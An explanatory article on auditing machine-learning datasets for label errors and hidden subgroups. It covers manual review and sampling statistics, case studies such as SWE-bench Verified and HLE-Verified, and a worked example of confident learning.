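# Auditing training data and labels for errors and hidden subgroups: human review compared with automated discovery

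## Label errors, hidden subgroups and what an audit looks for

Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled data, such as photographs, x-rays, sentences or exam questions that each come with an answer. Developers use one part of the data, the training set, to build a model and hold back another part, the test set, to measure how well the model does. Both steps assume that the answers are right. An audit checks that assumption. It also checks whether correct answers group together cases that a user of the model would want to keep apart.

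### Labels, label errors and ambiguous items

A label is the answer attached to an item. It can be a class ("horse"), a box around each car in a street scene, the reference answer to an exam question, or a record of which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. Annotators are the people or programs that assign labels. The label set, which some papers call the schema, is the list of labels they may use.

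A label error is a label that competent reviewers, given the labelling rules, agree is wrong. For example, if the label set contains both "horse" and "donkey", a clear photograph of a donkey labelled "horse" is an error. Anyone who knows the two animals can spot it within seconds and fix it by changing the label.

A hidden subgroup is a recognisable kind of case that shares a label with the rest of its class. For example, in a dataset of wrist x-rays labelled only "fracture" or "no fracture", a hairline crack and a complete break both get the label "fracture", though the crack may be much harder for a model to detect. Correcting individual labels cannot fix this, because the labels are correct but the label set has no category for hairline cracks.

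An item is ambiguous when competent reviewers do not converge on a single label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes three causes: the instructions may leave the answer open (does a mule count as a horse?), the data may be unclear (the animal is a brown smudge on the horizon), or the answer may depend on the annotator's own values. Clearer instructions can resolve the first kind of ambiguity but not the second. The paper also cites research on managers of annotation projects who treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a fault in the task. For items that stay ambiguous, a dataset can carry a soft label, which records a probability for each class, usually from the votes of several annotators (e.g. 0.7 horse, 0.3 donkey).

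It is tempting to run the inference the other way and take agreement as proof that a label is right. Harvey and colleagues warn against this, since annotators can share a misreading of the instructions. A simple model from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, helps to show why. They write each recorded label as a sum:

recorded label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + slip of the moment

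Asking more annotators averages out accidental mistakes, and also personal habits if those habits differ. It does not remove errors caused by a difficult item, because the difficulty pushes all the annotators toward the same wrong label.

Labels can also be missing. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known image collections to get a better reference. In the images they used from one of these, COCO, which shows everyday scenes with boxes around the objects, there were 36,781 original boxes. They counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and only 254 with the wrong class. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators were at least 80% confident, the number of missing boxes fell to 2,685. Some of the 16,219 missing boxes also reflect a difference in conventions, because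 the original annotators could mark a crowd as one group. A dataset's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers agreed to count as an error.

### Errors in training data and errors in test data

A model trained on a wrong label may repeat the mistake on new cases. A wrong label in the test set doesn't affect the model, but it makes the score wrong. If 5 labels in a test set of 100 are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%, and a worse model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score higher.

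Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for language models, illustrates how much faulty questions and answers can affect test scores. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of the questions sound as published, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. After the repairs, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or reference answer had been faulty. Human experts made the final decisions, but language models helped with the checking, which might bias the repaired answers towards what models tend to say.

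It is less clear whether such errors also change which model looks best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared models' accuracy on the published labels with their accuracy after people had fixed or removed the wrong ones. The ranking of 34 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, hardly changed. Penquitt and colleagues also found that rankings stayed largely the same on their re-annotated images, although the scores changed.

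The rankings were very different when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the ImageNet photographs whose labels they had corrected. The large model NASNet, first of 34 by the original labels, came 29th by the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They suggest this happened because bigger models are better at reproducing the annotators' regular mistakes. But some of the reversal may come from how they chose the photographs. Their program used the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to flag photographs whose labels might be wrong, and a photograph counted as corrected only if reviewers accepted the alternative label it proposed.

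Random label errors, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, follow no pattern and can affect any class. During training, they pull the model in many directions and partly cancel out. Systematic errors go the same way each time, as when annotators who have never seen a donkey label every donkey a horse, so a model can learn them as readily as it learns correct labels.

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, tested this on 500 heart ultrasound images in which people had outlined three structures by hand. They deliberately damaged some of the training outlines by leaving parts blank, shifting boundaries or merging one structure into another. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors followed a fixed pattern, such as always merging the heart muscle into the chamber it surrounds. Random errors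 did surprisingly little harm to a standard network trained on the damaged data. Systematic errors did clearly more harm when they moved boundaries or merged structures, although the network still performed reasonably well with moderate amounts of them. These results fit the argument, but they come from one small dataset with artificial errors.

Systematic label errors are more worrying than random ones, and Northcutt and colleagues report that human checking showed mainly systematic mislabelling in the benchmarks they examined.

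Systematic errors can also fall on one group of people. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one patient group's positive cases as negative. They trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones, then tested all of them on clean data. Accuracy dropped for the mislabelled group when a model could easily distinguish the two patient groups in the images, but there was no statistically significant drop when the groups were hard to distinguish. This is probably because a model that can recognise the group can learn a separate, wrong rule for it.

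Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require training and test data for high-risk AI systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies this duty from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

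### How an average hides a subgroup

Suppose every label in a test set is correct. The score can still mislead. Take 1,000 wrist x-rays with fractures, 900 of them ordinary breaks and 100 of them hairline cracks. A model finds 97% of the breaks and 60% of the cracks. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by the size of each group:

(900 × 0.97 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,000 = (873 + 60) / 1,000 = 93.3%

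A hospital that sees only the 93.3% cannot tell that the model misses two in every five cracks. It might even prefer this model to a rival that finds 93% of both kinds of fracture, since the rival's overall score is 93.0%. The rarer the subgroup, the less its errors lower the overall score. With 10 cracks among 1,000 fractures and the same two accuracies, the overall score would be 96.6%.

The model's mistakes are more informative than its score. It misses 27 breaks and 40 cracks, so cracks account for about 60% of the errors, though they make up only a tenth of the cases. Someone who reads through the 67 missed x-rays has a fair chance of noticing that most of them show cracks.

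In medicine, this problem is usually called hidden stratification, a term from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). It means that a model does much worse on a hidden subgroup than its overall score suggests. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give "lung cancer" as an example of a coarse label, since it covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. They worry about medicine in particular because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the most harmful misses may be the hardest to see in an average score. Their best-known finding is that a detector of collapsed lungs did far worse on patients without a chest drain, the device used to treat the condition.

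The hospital's records often do not show which fractures were hairline cracks. If they did, anyone could compute accuracy separately for hairline cracks and other fractures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, points out that the failures that matter to doctors do not always correspond to the information developers have, which is the reason to look for subgroups in the images themselves.

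### People reading items and programs finding structure

One of two broad ways to look for label errors and hidden subgroups is the manual audit, in which people examine items, labels or a model's mistakes and record what is wrong. Reviewers can recognise an object such as a donkey, consult the rulebook and notice something nobody had thought to ask about. But they are slow, and they can only report patterns they see.

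The other approach is to have a program search for structure. Some programs look for label errors by comparing labels with a model's predictions. Northcutt and colleagues used one such method, confident learning, to choose which labels people should check. Other programs look for subgroups, mostly using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item in a model, and items the model treats as similar have similar lists. Each x-ray can be pictured as a point in space, with similar x-rays close together.

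Clustering sorts such points into groups of near neighbours without using labels. In k-means, a common version, the user picks a number of groups, k. The program assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means separately within each class and looked for clusters in which the model made unusually many mistakes. In the wrist example, the hairline cracks would ideally form their own cluster, but they might not if the model represents cracks and breaks in much the same way.

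Precision and recall measure how well a program flags suspected label errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, and recall is the share of all real errors that the program flags. Suppose a dataset contains 500 wrong labels and a program flags 400 items. If reviewers confirm that 200 of them are mislabeled, precision is 200/400, or 50%, and recall is 200/500, or 40%.

Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall leaves errors in the data. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers only have to check the items the program flagged. Precision averaged 51% across the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many errors a real dataset contains, and estimating that number means examining items the program did not flag.

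Most real audits combine people and programs. Eight of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed about their annotation projects checked some of the labels by eye, usually informally. For larger collections, teams may let a program pick the items to check. In the 2021 benchmark study, a program flagged items, and five crowdworkers looked at each flagged item that went to review. Zhai and colleagues had language models attempt each exam question several times. Experts then judged the questions, using strong disagreement between the models' answers and the reference answer as one piece of evidence.

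Searches for subgroups similarly divide the work between a program and a person. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers trained a model to spot enlarged hearts, then ran a subgroup discovery method without giving it a list of groups to start from. Such a method is a program that proposes groups of items on which a model does badly. It returns a set of images and an error rate, and a person who can read the images still has to work out what they have in common, if anything.

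## Reviewing labels by hand: sampling, reviewers, cost and limits

The simplest audit is to open a dataset and read a hundred items. Producing an error rate or a corrected dataset also requires deciding what counts as an error, which items to read, who should read them, how many people should look at each one, and what to do with any errors they find. Careful choices take more time, and the published audits differ a lot in how much time went to each step.

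### Writing down what counts as an error

Auditors usually begin with a written list of error categories, because free-form notes are hard to count. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) used a short list to audit text that programs had collected from the web and sorted by language. Each line was labeled with a language. In three of the five collections, the lines came in pairs, and the label also implied that one line translated the other. Reviewers marked each line or pair as correct, in the wrong language, mistranslated, or not language at all (e.g. a product code or a string of broken characters). They also noted when correct text was only a short phrase or boilerplate.

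For Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues used 19 error categories: five for the question, four for the answer and ten for the worked solution. For instance, an answer could be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check or badly formatted.

A longer list of error categories gives whoever repairs the data more detail, but reviewers apply it less consistently. Kreutzer and colleagues had people who did not speak a language repeat some of the reviews done by people who did. On CCAligned, a collection of translations, the two groups agreed on 66% of items when they used all six categories and on 79% when they only judged items correct or incorrect. The list itself caused some of the trouble, because reviewers disagreed about what counted as a short phrase and no category covered text that was in the right language but sounded unnatural. A trial round on a few dozen items can quickly reveal such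 gaps before the main review starts.

### How many items to read

Auditors need a random sample to estimate an error rate. Using the first 400 rows can bias the estimate, because datasets are often sorted by class, source or date.

Suppose reviewers read 400 random items and find 14 label errors. The observed rate is 14/400, or 3.5%, but another 400 items would probably have given a slightly different number. A Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate might plausibly be. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

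(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.035 + 0.0048 ± 0.0186) / 1.0096

= about 2.1% and 5.8%

If auditors repeated the review with many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. In a dataset of 50,000 items, the interval corresponds to between 1,050 and 2,900 wrong labels. That is precise enough to decide whether the dataset needs work, but not to tell whether its error rate is lower than another dataset's rate of 4.5%.

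The size of the dataset hardly affects the width of the interval unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. A larger sample narrows the interval, but halving the width takes about four times as many items. With 56 errors in 1,600 items, the error rate is still 3.5%, and the interval runs from 2.7% to 4.5%.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which items were sampled, not for reviewers' mistakes. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer's false alarms can distort the result. Suppose the true error rate is 3.5%, and reviewers catch every error but also reject 2% of the correct labels. They will report an error rate of about 5.4%, and reviewing more items won't lower it. A second reviewer can help by checking the labels the first one rejected. This takes little extra work because there are few such labels, but it won't find errors the first reviewer missed.

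Random samples are much worse at finding small subgroups. If hairline cracks make up 0.5% of a collection of x-rays, each random draw has a 99.5% chance of being something else. The chance that 400 draws contain no cracks at all is

0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

If 0.5% of the x-rays show a crack, the auditors need to read about 598 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crack, since 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 0.05. They would expect only about three cracked x-rays in that sample, and these are easy to overlook. To expect ten, they would have to read 2,000.

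In stratified sampling, auditors draw a fixed number of items from each group, which guarantees that small groups appear in the sample. This requires records that show which group each item belongs to, so it cannot guarantee that a hidden subgroup appears.

### A hundred lines in each language

Kreutzer and colleagues sampled five multilingual web collections, taking 100 random lines from each language they checked, or all the lines if there were fewer. Fifty-one volunteers read about 21,000 lines from 205 language-specific collections, a tiny fraction of the billions of sentences available.

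Review time depended on the text and on how well the reviewer knew the language. A native speaker could check 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes, and a reviewer could just as quickly reject 100 lines that were plainly in the wrong language. Checking 100 lines of good text in an unfamiliar language took up to two hours of what the paper calls "detective work" with dictionaries and web searches. The time per line therefore ranged from roughly 1 to 72 seconds. Even if every collection had taken two hours, the whole audit would have needed 410 hours, about eight per volunteer.

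They found that 15 of the 205 collections had no correct lines in the sample and that 87 were less than half correct. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in one collection, mC4, was Twi, a language spoken mostly in Ghana. In CCAligned, all the Urdu translations in the usual script were correct, but almost none of those in Latin letters were. They also checked the language codes in another dataset, JW300. There, 48 of 417 codes named sign languages although the text was ordinary writing, mostly English or Spanish, a mistake that a person can spot from a single line. The likely cause was videos with sign-language interpretation on the source web pages.

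A sample of 100 lines gives only a rough estimate of the share that are correct. If 50 are correct, the Wilson interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so some of the 87 collections may be just over half correct. Finding no good lines is much more informative, because if even 3% of a collection were usable, 100 random lines would include at least one good line about 95% of the time.

Sampling by language also exposed problems that an overall average would have hidden. In mC4, 72% of the audited text was correct when every language counted equally, compared with 93% when languages were weighted by size. The eight largest languages had near-perfect text and made up more than 63% of the collection's lines. Someone who read 100 random lines would mostly see good English, Russian and Spanish, and might reasonably conclude that the data was fine.

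The figures have three weaknesses. Only one person rated each line, often without speaking the language. The volunteers deliberately concentrated on small languages, so the averages don't describe the whole collections. The instructions told reviewers to forgive imperfect translations, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality. Kreutzer and colleagues take the 79% match between speakers and non-speakers as strong evidence that non-speakers can rate the lines. That seems generous, since random guessing between two options would match half the time, and for Turkish the match was only 64%. But a reviewer who is wrong on a third of the lines can still recognise a collection with no usable text.

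They also tried automated cleaning. Filtering the worst CCAligned collections with a language-identification model raised the typical share of text in the right language from 13.8% to 43.9%, but it also removed over three quarters of the good sentences. For Lingala and Oromo, which already had few good sentences, this probably left too little text to train a model. Reading a sample was enough to show that the data was bad but did not provide a way to fix it.

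### How many reviewers, and what they see

A reviewer can check an item's existing label, or choose a label before seeing the existing one and then compare the two. Choosing first is less prone to bias, because people tend to favour a label that someone has proposed, but it is slower. Confirming that a photograph labelled "horse" shows a horse is quicker than finding the right name in a list of 200 animals.

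Reviewing harder material blind can take far more work than reviewing it with the label shown, because a reviewer who can't see the answer to an exam question has to solve it. Zhai and colleagues had language models make the blind attempts, eight per question, while human experts judged the published question, answer and solution directly.

The benefit of using several reviewers per item depends on how the auditors combine the judgements. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of the flawed items and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently:

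| Rule for rejecting an item | Flawed items that get through | Sound items lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer rejects it | 30% | 10% |
| At least two of three reject it | 22% | 3% |
| Any one of three rejects it | 3% | 27% |

A majority vote mainly keeps sound items from being rejected. Rejecting an item on a single objection removes nearly all the flawed items, but also more than a quarter of the good ones. That loss can be acceptable for a test set, which may still be useful at a third of its original size, but it would be too great for a small training set. Having a senior reviewer settle disagreements can work better than either rule, but it requires more expertise and more time per item.

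The table is also too optimistic, because a flaw that is hard to see will probably escape all three reviewers.

### SWE-bench Verified

This seems to be what happened with one of the best-known hand-checked benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether language models can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a written description of the problem and produces a fix, which is then checked by tests the model cannot see. These tests serve as the reference answer. They come from the project developers' own change, so they may reject a correct fix that differs from it.

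According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company hired 93 experienced Python developers to look for such faults in 1,699 of the problems. The developers first had to pass a test built from 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled with care. Three developers then reviewed each problem, rating the description and the tests from 0 (no fault) to 3 (severe). OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings and dropped any problem with a 2 or a 3 (the "any one of three" rule). It also dropped problems in which a reviewer had noted another major fault.

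This removed 68.3% of the problems and left about 540. OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, taking as many of the hardest as it could and choosing the rest at random. Its GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase was not just because the new set was easier.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second audit. It covered 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. In 26, they checked for features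 that the description did not mention, and the other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so flawed problems were bound to be overrepresented in that group. The rate for the full set of 500 is at least 16.4% (82/500), which assumes the other 362 problems are all sound. If one in ten of those were flawed too, the rate would be about 24%.

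Some of the other 362 problems may also be flawed, because a model that has seen the answer can pass an unfair test. One problem required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that the project had added such a parameter around that version. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory, which was its other reason for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

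Even the minimum is higher than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, an outside research group, had estimated. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs internet access. Reviewers are unlikely to notice that kind of fault unless they run the code.

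Three reviewers per problem let so many flaws through partly because the original collection was so bad. When most items are flawed, even a small share of misses makes up a large part of what remains. At a flaw rate of 16.4%, about 88 of the 540 problems that passed review would be flawed. Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 1,160 rejected problems were also flawed. The first review would then have caught 1,000 of 1,088 flawed problems, a respectable 92%.

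The flaws were also hard to see. In one problem, from a tool called pylint, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. The line that causes this looks like any other import. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three bugs together. The tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. To notice such flaws, a reviewer has to compare each test with the description and think about what a different correct solution would look like. The 2024 reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, although OpenAI gave them time to get to know the code.

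At the time of the first audit, in August 2024, the best systems solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so a failure was little evidence of whether the problem was fair. By the second audit, repeated failure by a strong model was a useful warning sign, so OpenAI could concentrate its reviewers on the problems where it occurred. The first audit needed 5,097 individual judgements, while the second needed 828 (six engineers on each of 138 problems), not counting the extra checks.

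In the human equivalent of blind labelling, an engineer would have fixed each bug before looking at the tests, then run the tests on that fix. This would probably have exposed many of the unfair tests. The 2024 reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 problems would take under 15 minutes to fix, 45 would take over an hour, and the other 259 would fall in between. Attempting every problem once would therefore take at least 110 hours and probably several hundred, which seems reasonable compared with 5,097 reviews.

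OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has since had an audit of its own.

### Correcting, dropping or marking as uncertain

OpenAI dealt with flawed problems by dropping them. This takes the least work because nobody has to find the right answer, but it can change what the dataset measures, especially if faults are more common in some kinds of item than in others. Correcting an item keeps it in the dataset but takes longer, and the correction also needs review because it can introduce a new error. Auditors can also keep a doubtful item and mark it as uncertain, which leaves the decision to whoever uses the data.

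Scale Labs, part of the company that built Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, describes a $500,000 prize pool for writing the exam's questions, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes checking each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The research organisation FutureHouse later used a mix of human and AI review and judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading.

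Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba published their repaired version, HLE-Verified, in February 2026. In the first stage, outside specialists gave a yes-or-no verdict on each question, answer and solution. In-house experts then weighed these verdicts together with the models' blind attempts, and passed a question only if they had positive reasons to think both the question and its answer were right. Only 668 questions (27%) passed.

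In the second stage, two teams of experts separately proposed repairs, correcting the question first, then the solution, then the answer. A final reviewer chose between the proposals or combined them, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test. This produced the 1,143 repaired questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) each have a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

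More than 27% of the exam's questions had correct answers, because about half of those that did not pass the first stage still had a valid answer. The weakest part of those questions was the worked solution. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only that solution, which does not affect a model's score.

Incorrect answers made up most of the answer faults, accounting for 80% in physics, 89% in mathematics and 97% in biology and medicine. One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the published answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brain. Faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% of question faults were errors of notation or formatting that changed the meaning, while in physics the most common fault was ambiguous wording.

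Other corrections depend on a convention. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the draft would be accepted if the two models were identical. The published answer was just under 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The reviewers changed it to 100%, which is right in theory. An engineer might reasonably have preferred the original answer, and a clearer question would have avoided the problem.

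Scores rose for all seven models in the paper's results table, which covers only questions without images. The last two columns show the questions where the reviewers had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
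| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions. This suggests that the reviewers changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only exam. The models' ranking stayed the same except for one broken tie, but some gaps narrowed. DeepSeek-V3.2 had been 5 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking and ended up less than 2 points behind. The Qwen model also comes from Alibaba, but it gained less than most of the other models, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

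After the repairs, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. Many of these questions may have looked hard only because their published answers were wrong. But the same pattern would appear if the repairs were biased towards the models' own answers.

The uncertain questions reflect the limits of the reviewers as well as those of the exam. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle what was right. In engineering and the humanities, around three quarters of the questions that had not passed the first stage were labelled uncertain, and the reviewers called hardly any of the worked solutions to these questions definitely wrong. The 1,811 verified and revised questions therefore make a cleaner exam than the original, but one that leans more towards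 the sciences.

The exam's makers have since released their own smaller set, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page describes it as a refined and updated version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include an image.

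## Ranking suspect labels with a model's own predictions

If only a few labels in a hundred are wrong, reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on correct ones. They can use the predictions of a model trained on the same kind of data to find labels that are more likely to be wrong. For example, if a model trained on thousands of photographs of horses and donkeys gives a photograph labelled "horse" a 95% chance of showing a donkey, either the label or the model is wrong.

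When a model disagrees with a label, the model is often wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the model is right about 95% of the photographs. Among 1,000 photographs, it will disagree with about 28 of the 30 wrong labels, but also with about 49 of the 970 correct ones, so only a little over a third of the disagreements are label errors. Most methods therefore also use the model's confidence, so that reviewers can start with the strongest disagreements.

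### Predictions for items the model has not seen

Comparing a model's predictions with the labels fails on photographs the model trained on, because a large network can memorise a wrong label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, using labels that contained real human mistakes. Training continued until the networks reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. The comparison then caught at most 1% of the errors.

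Cross-validation ensures that each item's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that item's label. In the five-fold version, a program splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four of them and predicts the labels of the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so it needs five training runs instead of one.

Without cross-validation, a model's predictions can miss many more label errors. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, tested this with the simplest method, which flags every item whose label differs from the prediction. On two sets of film reviews, recall was 64 and 82 percentage points lower when the model had trained on the labels it was predicting.

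Cross-validation only stops a model from memorising individual mistakes. If annotators labelled most donkeys as horses, all five models learn to do the same, and their predictions agree with the wrong labels.

### Confident learning, step by step

Flagging every disagreement works badly when a model is more confident about some classes than others. If a dataset has far more horses than donkeys, the model may predict "horse" too often and flag many correctly labelled donkeys. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each class. The method needs only the given labels and the cross-validated probabilities, so it works with any classifier that produces probabilities.

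Take ten photographs, six labelled "horse" and four labelled "donkey":

| Photograph | Given label | Probability of horse | Probability of donkey | Probable true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | horse | 0.95 | 0.05 | horse |
| 2 | horse | 0.95 | 0.05 | horse |
| 3 | horse | 0.90 | 0.10 | horse |
| 4 | horse | 0.90 | 0.10 | horse |
| 5 | horse | 0.70 | 0.30 | not counted |
| 6 | horse | 0.10 | 0.90 | donkey |
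| 7 | donkey | 0.35 | 0.65 | donkey |
| 8 | donkey | 0.45 | 0.55 | donkey |
| 9 | donkey | 0.55 | 0.45 | donkey |
| 10 | donkey | 0.95 | 0.05 | horse |

The threshold for a class is the average probability that the model gives to that class among the items that carry its label:

horse: (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.10) / 6 = 0.75

donkey: (0.65 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.425

An item counts as a probable horse if its horse probability is at least 0.75, and as a probable donkey if its donkey probability is at least 0.425. If an item reaches more than one threshold, the method assigns it to the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count, as with photograph 5.

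Photograph 9 shows why the thresholds matter. It is labelled a donkey, but the model scores horse slightly higher, at 0.55 to 0.45, so the simplest method would flag it. For this model, though, 0.55 is a low score for a horse and 0.45 is a normal score for a donkey, so with thresholds the photograph counts as a donkey and is not flagged.

The next step is a table of given labels against probable true labels, which the paper calls the confident joint:

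| Given label | Probably horse | Probably donkey |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 4 | 1 |
| donkey | 1 | 3 |

The first row adds up to only five, although six photographs have the label "horse". To make up for the missing one, the method multiplies that row by 6/5, which gives 4.8 and 1.2. The second row is already complete. Dividing everything by ten turns the counts into an estimated joint distribution, the share of the dataset with each combination of given and true label:

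| Given label | Truly horse | Truly donkey |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| donkey | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The two cells where the labels differ give the estimated error rate, 0.12 + 0.10 = 22%, or 2.2 photographs out of ten.

To choose which photographs to flag, the method ranks all ten by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Photograph 10 has the lowest margin (0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90), followed by photograph 6 (−0.80) and photograph 9 (−0.10). The method rounds 2.2 down to 2 and flags photographs 10 and 6.

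The paper also describes other ways to flag items, such as taking them directly from the off-diagonal cells of the first table, which gives the same two photographs here. The authors' free software, cleanlab, can also convert each margin into a quality score between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) uses this score to rank items without a cut-off.

The table of classes can also reveal faults in the label set. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is that the label set contains both.

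### What confident learning assumes

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class:

P(given label | true label, item) = P(given label | true label)

Under this assumption, an annotator is as likely to mistake a donkey for a horse in a sharp close-up as in a blurred, distant photograph. The paper defends the assumption by pointing out that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. That is a good reason to think that errors depend on the class, but it doesn't show that they depend only on the class.

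Real error rates vary a lot by class. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had all 400,000 pages of a scanned document collection reviewed against written criteria and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. But within a class, difficult items are probably mislabeled more often than easy ones. An annotator is more likely to miss a hairline crack than a complete break, though both belong to the class "fracture".

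If the assumption holds, the method can find every error even when the model's probabilities are somewhat off, as long as they fall on the right side of the thresholds. In the paper's example, a dog is mislabelled "fox". The ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the method can still recognise the dog if the model's estimate is a little under 0.9.

The proof also requires that real horses get the label "horse" more often than donkeys do. If annotators label every donkey a horse, this condition fails, and changing the threshold won't help.

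### Training loss and the area under the margin

A simpler method ranks items by their loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For most classifiers, the loss on an item is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the item's label. Photograph 10 has a loss of 3.0, photograph 6 has 2.3 and photograph 9 has 0.8. With two classes, ranking by loss and ranking by margin always give the same order.

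With more than two classes, ranking by loss and ranking by margin can disagree. Suppose a model gives one photograph labelled "horse" a 30% chance of being a horse and 10% for each of seven other animals. It gives another photograph labelled "horse" 40% for horse and 60% for donkey. Ranking by loss puts the first photograph higher on the list of suspects, because its loss is 1.2 against 0.9. Ranking by margin puts the second higher, because its margin is −0.2 against +0.2. Loss picks out items whose predictions are spread over many classes, while margin picks out items that look like one particular other class.

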